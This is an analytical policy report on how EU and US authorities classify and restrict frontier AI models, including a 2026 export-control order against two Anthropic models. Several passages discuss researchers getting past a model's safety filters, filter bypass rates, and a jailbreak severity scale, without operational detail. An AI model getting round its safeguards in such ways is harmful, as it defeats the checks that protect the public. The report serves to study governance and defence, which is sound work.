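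The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Northlight's turnover were €2 billion, it could pay up to €60 million. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could pay up to €15 million, because 3% would be only €3 million. The same limit applies to withholding information or access, although Christoph gives a lower one, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. The fine applies only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

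If Northlight could gain €30 million by skipping its safety tests, the maximum fine would deter it only if it had more than a 50% chance of having to pay. For a developer with large European sales, having its model withdrawn from the market may be a bigger threat.

### The developer's right to be heard

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send Northlight its preliminary findings and let it respond. Under Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, the company has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes of evidence. Northlight can ask to see the Commission's file only after it has received the findings. It gets the documents that the findings mention, with confidential passages removed. A few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can usually see the unredacted file, but must keep it confidential. Neither they nor Northlight can see internal documents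 of the Commission or the Scientific Panel.

Before it opens proceedings, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It also needs a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act, so a high capability score alone would not be enough.

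These rules cover evaluations and fines, but not classification. Article 94 also gives AI developers the procedural rights that other companies have under EU market surveillance law, but it belongs to the part of the Act on supervision and enforcement. To contest a designation, Northlight would rely mainly on the reassessment procedure, its general rights under EU law and an appeal to the EU courts. It would have no detailed timetable like the one for fines.

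### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Developers already had to comply during the previous year, when the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. It still regards these dialogues as "a first tool of choice" and may use its formal powers when they are not sufficient, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes the channels it has also opened for complaints and whistleblowers.

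In late August, the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) calls this the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act. The requests followed several hacking incidents involving AI models, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026), but the Commission didn't name the companies.

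Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was still reviewing the replies in October. Chinese companies were among those that received requests. A request doesn't mean that a company has broken the law, and the Commission could send one without having decided whether any of the company's models carries systemic risk.

The Scientific Panel first met in the summer. On 9 October, it held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of models, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI systems that improve themselves. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, updated on 5 November, mentions no alert.

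The Commission does not appear to have announced any designation or successful rebuttal by then, or to have published the list that Article 52 requires. An unofficial claim that it has designated three models remains unconfirmed. The class may still contain models, because a model can enter through the first route without a Commission decision. Developers have had to report such models since August 2025, and several have probably done so privately.

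Limited staff may explain some of the delay. About 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Christoph thinks the office has too few people for its task and that even fewer independent evaluators are qualified to test the leading models. But the Commission shouldn't need many people to publish the names of models that developers have already reported.

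### How well the procedure coordinates developers

The compute threshold has several features of a good focal point. It is public, it is the same for every developer selling in the EU, and one authority interprets it. A developer knows its own training compute and can estimate a competitor's, so it can predict fairly well whether the competitor will have the same duties, even without a list. The burden of proof makes this prediction more reliable, because the competitor can't leave the class simply by interpreting ambiguous tests in its own favour.

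The procedure is less useful for coordinating restraint. If Northlight learns that a competitor's model is in the class, it can expect the competitor to test the model, reduce its risks and report incidents. But it can't infer that the competitor will delay the release, which it would need to know in the assurance game. Northlight could learn that directly only from a restriction under Article 93 or an interim measure.

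The compute threshold is also only a proxy for dangerous ability. The Commission can correct individual cases through rebuttals and designations, but competitors learn little from these corrections if its reasons stay secret. If Heron were missing from a published list, a competitor couldn't tell whether the Commission had accepted Northlight's arguments, had not yet decided or had not updated the list. Even if the competitor knew that the rebuttal had succeeded, it wouldn't know whether the same arguments would work for its own model.

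Confidential compliance dialogues have a similar drawback, though they are probably quicker than formal proceedings and may let developers speak more openly. If the AI Office persuades Northlight to adopt an expensive safeguard, Northlight can't be sure its competitors have received the same advice. Binding commitments under Article 93 could help if the Commission published them, since competitors would then know what it considers adequate.

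The European experience so far can't show how much of any coordination comes from publicity rather than enforcement. Companies signed the Code of Practice before the Commission could fine anyone, which suggests they wanted a common standard. But they knew fines were coming, and the Commission had told them non-signatories could expect more requests for information. Christoph argues that large online platforms took the EU's Digital Services Act more seriously once the Commission began investigating them, although it imposed no fines in the first year. He doesn't measure this change, and the platforms knew they could face fines later.

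The Commission could make its rulings more useful to competitors without changing the Act. It could publish the list with the date and route of each classification, along with a short explanation of each successful rebuttal. An explanation such as "the model performs far below current leaders on hacking and biology" would help other developers predict a ruling on their own models, and it needn't reveal how Northlight trained Heron.

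## Who decides under American federal and state law

The United States has no federal statute that classifies AI models as the EU's AI Act does. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, relies on a classified threshold and voluntary participation by developers. The main state laws leave each developer to apply its own thresholds, though California is considering stronger powers.

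### The order step by step

Section 3 of the order gave federal agencies 60 days to create a test for models and a framework for working with developers. The Treasury Department, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) share the main responsibility. They must develop a classified way to measure "advanced cyber capabilities" and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. They share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the order doesn't guarantee that a developer will see the result for even its own model.

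The order then gives "such a determination" to the Director of the NSA, who must consult CISA and White House advisers but doesn't need their agreement. "Such a determination" could mean the choice of threshold, the decision on each model, or both. Hickok reads it as the decision on each model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as both, and objects that nobody outside the agency would be able to catch its mistakes.

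If a model is over the threshold, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The public may have to wait longer, since the order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves. News reports often wrongly describe the period as 30 days before release to the public.

The developer and the government choose these partners together. The aim is to let critical infrastructure operators find and fix their flaws before attackers get a similar model. Another part of the order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible recipients of covered models. A ruling that a model is over the threshold can therefore speed up access for defenders while slowing it for everyone else.

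Under its closing clause, Section 3 cannot be read to authorise compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. A developer can decline to take part, and the order sets no penalty for declining. But the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, including the export controls that the Commerce Department used against two Anthropic models ten days later.

Under a final clause, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A developer that disagreed with the NSA Director therefore couldn't use the order to demand reasons, a second test or a faster decision. The order also doesn't set a deadline for rulings, provide a procedure for reassessment or require publication of a list of covered models, each of which would help competitors plan.

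### The framework nobody outside can read

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but did not publish it. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Officials presented the framework to companies at the White House on 4 August. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). But *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself.

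Outsiders know about the framework's contents only through leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. A closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps private. The framework apparently does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk".

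This differs from the fixed threshold of hacking ability the order seems to provide for. Suppose a model scores 60 on the classified test when the best competitor scores 55. That model is state of the art, so the framework could cover it. If a competitor then releases a model that scores 80, a new model that scores 60 might escape review even though it is as capable as the earlier model that scored 60. The NSA may well use a fixed score in practice, but developers who have not seen the test can't tell whether it does.

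The exclusion of open models is a bigger gap. According to the same report, the framework does not restrict them after release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source as saying that companies cooperate to stay in the government's "good graces", which matters little to Chinese developers. Many of the best open models are Chinese, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen. An American company that delays a closed model could therefore lose customers to an open model of similar ability that the US government has not reviewed. The administration may still restrict Chinese models by other means, such as procurement rules.

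Some companies that make open models are unhappy about being left out. Nolan reports that some worry customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved", and that others don't know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Axios also reports that employees' access would be limited, which Nolan takes to mean the developer's own staff. If so, a company that took part could lose up to a month of using its best model for its own research. The restriction would also limit the damage an unreleased model could do inside the company.

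Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. That makes the test results more relevant to the final product, but it also means the government learns about a dangerous model late. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, calls this kind of gap the "undisclosed-models loophole". Its example is a hypothetical "Mythos 5.5" that is better at hacking than Mythos 5 and that a company's foreign employees could use freely because the government knows little about it. The institute wants the rules to cover such systems at any stage of development.

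The NSA seems to want broad access too. In late August its deputy director told an audience that the agency wanted access to "all" models, but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). A developer that submits its model therefore can't check whether its competitors have done the same.

### Is the order voluntary in practice?

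Critics on the left and right say the arrangement amounts to a licensing system. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, makes the fullest version of this argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). It argues that the administration now decides what standards models must meet, who gets early access and when the public can have them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, also describes a "de facto licensing regime" and expects it to be more burdensome than President Biden's rules.

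The main evidence is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, two weeks after the export-control order against Anthropic, OpenAI announced that it would first release the model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model the next day. Google also gave the government early access to a hacking model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before announcing it on 21 July.

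A rough calculation shows why a company might agree to such a request without believing that punishment is likely. OpenAI waited 13 days, while Anthropic's models were offline for 19. Suppose a company cares only about lost days of sales, and r is the chance that refusing will lead to a 19-day shutdown. Waiting is cheaper when

19r > 13, or r > 68%.

But a shutdown probably costs more per day than a delay, because it takes away a product that customers already depend on. If each day of shutdown costs three times as much as a day of delay, waiting is cheaper when r is above 13/57, or about 23%.

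The case for calling this a licence is incomplete. A licensing law makes it illegal to release a product without permission, which Executive Order 14409 does not do. The events of June and early July came before the framework was finished, so they are evidence of how the administration handled individual requests, not of how it runs the framework. OpenAI may have agreed partly because it shared the government's concerns or wanted good relations with a large customer. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate.

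A more revealing case would be a developer that declined a review and released its model anyway. If the government then used export controls against it without evidence of a special danger, the critics would be right. For now, "voluntary under pressure" seems a fair description. The order coordinates developers to the extent that they expect the government to use powers that come from outside the order.

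The GPT-5.6 episode was at least public, because OpenAI itself announced the restriction. Competitors could see that OpenAI was waiting and, later, that it had stopped waiting, but not which test result or level of ability had led to the government's request. They therefore learned little about how the government would treat their own models.

### The reasons for secrecy

The order classifies the test and the threshold. This may be because, as Hickok suggests, an adversary who saw the test could work out which attacks the government can and can't detect. A secret test is also harder for a developer to train a model to pass.

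These reasons don't explain why the framework is also secret, since the order never classified it. A White House official told Axios that the administration need not "broadcast" something merely because it is unclassified. The official was asserting the administration's discretion more than explaining the secrecy. Forlini notes that the administration might have security concerns or might not want outside advice.

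A columnist at Semafor partly defends the secrecy. He argues that nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe, so the government is not hiding a reliable safety test. He thinks the reviews mainly give officials early warning of new capabilities that could help American hackers as well as defenders, and that a government would want to keep this information private. This is a good argument for keeping results secret, but a weaker one for hiding which kinds of model the framework covers or what happens during the 30 days.

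One critic, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks rules for such an important technology shouldn't be both secret and voluntary. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* points out a problem for smaller companies: those that officials didn't brief must decide whether to join a scheme they can't read. Another critic, Representative Lori Trahan, has a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would put a civilian agency in charge.

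The choice of agency also raises a question of bias. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which has been fighting Anthropic in court over the department's attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk". Even if the NSA Director judged Anthropic's models fairly, competitors couldn't easily tell whether the dispute had influenced a ruling against one of them or whether they should expect the same treatment.

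In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its process. Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) described the administration's oversight as unpredictable and its standards as opaque. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Senator Adam Schiff's office, 2026), the senators gave officials 30 days to explain publicly how they decide that a model is risky enough to restrict. They allowed for a classified annex, so they were not asking for the test itself. MeriTalk reported that they also argued that a good process "requires a statutory framework". The White House's framework for testing models was still unpublished on 10 September, after the 30 days had passed, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

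### State laws and the developer's own threshold

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, lets each developer choose its own threshold, but the threshold is public. The law's main duties apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework that explains how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

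No official decides whether a model has crossed the developer's threshold. But the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. Suppose a company promises extra safeguards for any model that completes a simulated network attack in at least half of its runs. If it releases a model that succeeds in 60% of runs without those safeguards, the attorney general could seek a penalty. If the company had set its threshold at 70%, the same release would not break its promise.

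The law therefore makes a company's promises more reliable without making them stricter. Competitors benefit because they can read one another's thresholds and know that breaking a promise may lead to a fine. But precise promises are easier to enforce, so cautious lawyers have a reason to recommend vague wording. A fine of $1 million is small for a company with $500 million in revenue, and bad publicity may deter the company more.

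New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Its maximum fine rises to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, which can reduce a developer's freedom to interpret its own results generously. But an auditor who can only check whether a developer follows its own framework has no basis for objecting that the framework is too lenient.

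Two other California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern private examiners. SB 813 covers independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that the state certifies to judge whether a developer meets safety standards. AB 1405 covers AI auditors more generally, including their independence from the companies they audit. Under these measures, a private body can decide whether to vouch for a developer but can't forbid it to release a model. The body's judgement therefore affects competitors only if customers, insurers, courts or regulators give it weight. An early draft of SB 813 would have given that judgement a lot of weight by letting certified developers use their certificate as a defence in some injury lawsuits.

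### Anthropic's proposal for court orders

In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of experts how to strengthen these laws. Anthropic replied on 15 October with a letter proposing that independent evaluators send their findings about risks to the state's attorney general. Where those findings pointed to a catastrophe in the near future, that official could go to court, and a judge could block the model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*.

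The letter also addresses the weaknesses of private auditing. Infobae's *Anthropic pidió a California que los tribunales puedan suspender modelos de IA* (2026) reports that evaluators would have about as much access as the company's own risk staff. Companies would pay into a state-managed fund instead of paying their evaluators directly. The state would rate evaluators on their reasoning and their record of finding risks, and could assign them by lottery or rotation. An evaluator would then have less reason to please the company it examines, though it would still want a good rating from the state.

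Anthropic was less enthusiastic about a "kill switch", a way to turn off a whole model. It agreed that every leading developer should be able to stop its models quickly, but warned that a law that covered only this would give false comfort. It thought turning off one misbehaving agent or one customer's access would usually work better. CNA's early report, *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*, stated that the company opposed kill-switch requirements, but a later version of the same Reuters story, Rozen's *Anthropic fait savoir au gouverneur de Californie que les tribunaux devraient pouvoir*, mentions only the warning.

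OpenAI wrote to Newsom on 20 October, supporting shutdown controls and auditors inside companies, but it did not support blocking a model. Newsom's office did not immediately comment on Anthropic's letter. In November, California's government published proposals that would give officials more power than Anthropic had suggested.

The two designs differ mainly in who has to go to court. Under Anthropic's proposal, the state must persuade a judge before a model goes offline, so a dangerous model may stay in use for several more days. The November proposals instead require the developer to persuade a judge to put a model back online, which may keep a harmless model offline for several days. A bipartisan group of US senators discussed a third version in September, which would let the federal government block a release and let the company challenge the decision in federal court. Congress left for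 its pre-election break without acting on it.

The case for letting officials act before going to court is stronger when judges are slow and when missing a real danger would be much worse than a needless shutdown. Requiring officials to go to court first protects against the risk that they overestimate the danger or abuse the power. Anthropic has its own reasons to want that protection, given its experience in June and its preparations to sell shares to the public.

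A court order would also be useful to competitors, because judges usually publish their reasons and another developer could learn what kind of evidence had justified a block. But such orders would be rare. Anthropic's draft federal bill, as Infobae describes it, would allow a block only if a model risked killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Developers would learn little from such a ruling about how to handle a worrying model that fell below that threshold.

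### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump signed a one-page accord on safety controls with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the developer of Grok. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An external auditor would also check the monitoring independently, and a board committee would review the audits and make sure the company fixed any problems, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

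The auditor assesses whether controls work, not whether a model is over a capability threshold, so two companies could both pass their audits while using very different thresholds. The final decision also stays inside each company, because the board committee acts on the auditor's findings.

The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding", and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a turn towards lighter regulation after the June order. The accord might still have some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating AI companies for possible deceptive practices, and it could have another reason to act if a company publicly promised an audit and then skipped it.

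At a later meeting on 3 December, CNA reports, the companies agreed to announce by the end of the month how they would implement their internal controls, and to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees will "aim" to meet by the same day. These dates make it easier to see whether a company is keeping its promise, but competitors can't learn from them when it would hold back a model.

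The federal and state arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Threshold | What is public | Binding force | Route of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA Director | A classified level of hacking ability | The order, but not the threshold or the framework | None under the order, though agencies keep other powers | None under the order |
| SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 | The developer, with audits in Illinois | The one in its own safety framework | The safety framework | Fines in California and New York for breaking the law | The developer can defend itself in court if the state seeks a fine |
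| Anthropic's proposal to California | A judge, at the attorney general's request | A near-term risk of catastrophic harm | Risk reports every six months and, normally, the court's order | A court order | A higher court |
| White House accord | A committee of the company's board | No common threshold | The one-page accord | A voluntary promise | None |

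## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

The Commerce Department made the first American decision to take a leading AI model off the market. It acted under export-control law, not through any of these arrangements, and reversed the decision within three weeks.

### From release to recall and back

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The case for selling Fable 5 to the public depended on its safeguards, because without them it would have been as good at hacking as Mythos 5.

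Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon reported a way around those safeguards. An official told Axios that the administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Such a letter notifies one company that it needs an export licence for a named item, and it takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Anthropic now needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in the letter, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

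Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including American customers, whom the order didn't cover.

By the following Monday, Anthropic's technical staff were negotiating at the Commerce Department. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), that dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

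Mythos 5 came back first, even though it was the version with fewer safeguards. Commerce could vet a short list of organisations but not the general public. The sequence suggests that officials cared at least as much about who had access to the model as about what it could do.

### Were the safeguards good enough?

Both sides accepted that Amazon's researchers had got past a safeguard. They disagreed about whether this made the models too dangerous to offer.

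David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, put the government's case most strongly. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts his claims that the weakness allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. The official who spoke to Axios made the more modest argument that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. That argument could justify a short delay even if Fable 5's safeguards were better than anyone else's.

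To support its claim that the weakness gave attackers nothing new, Anthropic tried to reproduce the results in Amazon's report with less capable models. It found that GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, among others, could identify the same software flaws. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its small model Haiku 4.5.

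Anthropic explained that it had deliberately set its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, which leaves a margin of safety around the dangerous ones. In its view, the reported technique had got into that margin but no further. Anthropic had said at launch that someone would probably find more serious weaknesses eventually.

If Anthropic's comparison is right, it is a good answer to the Amazon report but weaker evidence that Fable 5 was safe. A technique that unlocks a harmless ability might, with more work, unlock a harmful one, and a comparison with weaker models can't show whether it would. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) had mentioned only minor flaws, not the exploit.

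The government gave outsiders even less evidence to judge by, since Lutnick's letter included no test results. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. They know the subject well, although some presumably wanted the model for their own work.

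### The tests and promises behind the reversal

Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique in Amazon's report. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, then tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

This is a company's summary of a government test, and it gives no scores. If the summary is accurate, the order is harder to defend, because CAISI thought highly even of the safeguards that had prompted it. The government could answer that it didn't know this on 12 June, or that a model this capable needed even better safeguards.

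The new filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, Anthropic says. That would not be enough on its own against a patient attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%.

In practice, repeated attempts are not independent, and Anthropic monitors for misuse. The company also says the answers that do get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The filter also affects honest users, because it flags more harmless programming requests than before and passes them to an older model.

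According to DW's summary of Lutnick's final letter, Anthropic also promised to look for security risks and deal with them, to cooperate with the government on protocols for future models as well as the two the order covered, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed.

Anthropic's own list goes further. It will give the government early access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and provide technical staff to help test both. It will also quickly share information about serious weaknesses, provide computing power for joint research and work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard.

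As a step towards that standard, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score four things:

- how far the technique takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily others could find it

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first two. The government might have scored it differently, but both sides would have known which question they disagreed about. But the draft is mainly a guide for developers and gives no score at which a government should take a model offline.

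### Was using Fable 5 an export?

Lutnick's letter relied on two legal provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in an analysis for Mondaq. One is in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other is in the export regulations and lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

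Commerce has regularly used is-informed letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, since it covered every foreign national. A rule about Russian or Chinese military intelligence is an awkward basis for barring people from countries such as Canada.

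The more basic difficulty is that Anthropic hadn't sent the model anywhere. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, a Fable 5 user types a question and gets an answer, and never sees the weights, design or source code. Commerce itself said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover it.

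One of Commerce's two possible replies is that access might give away the technology gradually. A foreign developer can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing this to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes the machine-readable version of a program, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it with great effort.

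The other reply is that some answers are themselves controlled technology, because they contain information needed to develop or use restricted hacking tools. Rozenshtein considers this arguable, and it fits the government's worry better. But the letter restricted both models entirely, including their harmless answers, so Commerce would have to show that it couldn't separate out the dangerous ones. Whether it could show this again depends on how good the filters were.

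Rozenshtein calls the order's legal basis plausible, while Harvard Law Review is more doubtful. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The uncertainty gave competitors reason to worry, because if Commerce's reading was right, any American company that offers a capable model online could receive a similar letter at any time.

### What competitors did next

By 25 June, two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government has asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials made the request because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that "this is what's happening with models of that caliber".

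OpenAI released the model the next day to about 20 companies. The government had approved each one, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) uses milder wording, saying that the companies were on a list OpenAI had "shared with the government". OpenAI objected that such a process keeps the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders, and said it shouldn't become "the long-term default". It agreed to the process because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

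OpenAI had some safety reasons of its own for a phased release. Its tests put the strongest version, Sol, below the Critical hacking threshold in its safety framework, but the company acknowledged that tests can't capture every way of using a model. It might have staggered the launch anyway, though probably not with 20 customers.

CAISI tested GPT-5.6 further before the broad release on 9 July. A White House official then denied to Axios that the government had cleared the model, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." This is correct about Executive Order 14409, but it is hard to believe as a description of the previous two weeks, because officials had approved the first customers.

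The other large American developers did not follow a common pattern.

| Developer | Conduct after the order | Known government request to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies at first, and released it broadly after 13 days | Yes |
| Google | Postponed Gemini 3.5 Pro from June to July, and gave the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber | None |
| Meta | Released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July and let outside developers build on it | None |
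| SpaceXAI | Released Grok 4.5 broadly on 8 July | None |

Info-Tech's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) reports Google's delay only as a missed launch date. AI companies often miss launch dates, so the delay is weak evidence of restraint. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) announced a public preview for developers on the same day GPT-5.6 became widely available. According to Park's *SpaceXAI ships Grok 4.5*, SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 without any safety documentation.

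These launches don't show that Meta and SpaceXAI ignored a threshold. Axios reported that Grok 4.5 trailed the largest models from OpenAI and Anthropic in SpaceXAI's own comparison, so it may have been well below whatever threshold the government had in mind. Anthropic released a less capable model, Sonnet 5, on the day Commerce lifted the controls. The releases fit a rule that models about as capable as Mythos 5 start with a restricted launch and weaker ones don't. But GPT-5.6 is the only model from outside Anthropic known to have met that description, which is very little evidence for such a rule.

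The government's testing agreements with developers predate the order, so they are not a sign of its influence either. CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as SpaceXAI's AI business was then known, on 5 May (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Its partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic began in 2024.

### Why did OpenAI hold back?

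OpenAI might have treated the order as a focal point. If every developer had learned from the order that models like Mythos 5 were over a threshold, OpenAI could have expected the others to hold back too. Mythos 5 could also have served as the threshold. "As capable as Mythos 5" is vague, but competitors all know the model and can compare their own test scores with those Anthropic has published.

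The timing doesn't fit this explanation well. Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale on 1 July, but OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 restricted for another eight days. If OpenAI had been holding back because Anthropic was, it would have wanted to release at once. OpenAI may have needed a few days to prepare, and it added partners during the preview, but it appears to have been waiting for the government. No developer seems to have restricted a model after the order unless officials asked it to.

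OpenAI more plausibly complied because it feared a similar order, which it could have feared without an explicit threat. Anthropic had refused a request to pause and lost both models within days. Two weeks later, OpenAI received its own request. It had expected to stagger the release, but not to need government approval for each customer, and it accepted that as well.

However, OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month, so their discussions began before the order. Rozenshtein also noted reports that the government had no plans to use export controls on other models with similar hacking abilities. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation (Fortune, 2026), but a company that feared the government would probably not say so in a blog post.

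The evidence best supports the explanation that officials put separate, direct pressure on OpenAI. They asked the company to limit the release and approved its first customers, and Lutnick discussed the model with Sam Altman two days before the launch. If nobody asked Meta and SpaceXAI to limit their releases, this explanation also accounts for why they released their models normally.

OpenAI most likely restricted this model at this time because of the request, and the order against Anthropic probably made OpenAI more afraid to refuse. The order's effect can't be measured, because nobody knows what OpenAI would have agreed to on 11 June. There is little sign that expectations about other developers influenced the decision.

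### What the order lacked as a ruling

The order could hardly have worked as a focal point for competitors. Everyone soon knew that the government had restricted two models, since Anthropic announced it the same night, but the letter set no capability threshold. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), the letter mentioned the risk that military intelligence in China, Russia and elsewhere would use the models, without giving the evidence. A developer with a similar model couldn't tell whether the order was a response to the capabilities of Anthropic's models, their safeguards or Anthropic's refusal to pause.

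On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). They asked whether other public models had the same ability, whether Commerce had tested them against the same standard, what would lead it to lift the restriction, and who would decide. A published ruling would have answered most of these in advance.

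Lutnick's letter of 26 June reversing the order was no more informative. It referred to "appropriate safeguards" without saying what made them appropriate, so competitors trying to learn how to avoid an order or get one lifted could only observe that Anthropic had trained a filter, made some promises and negotiated for over two weeks.

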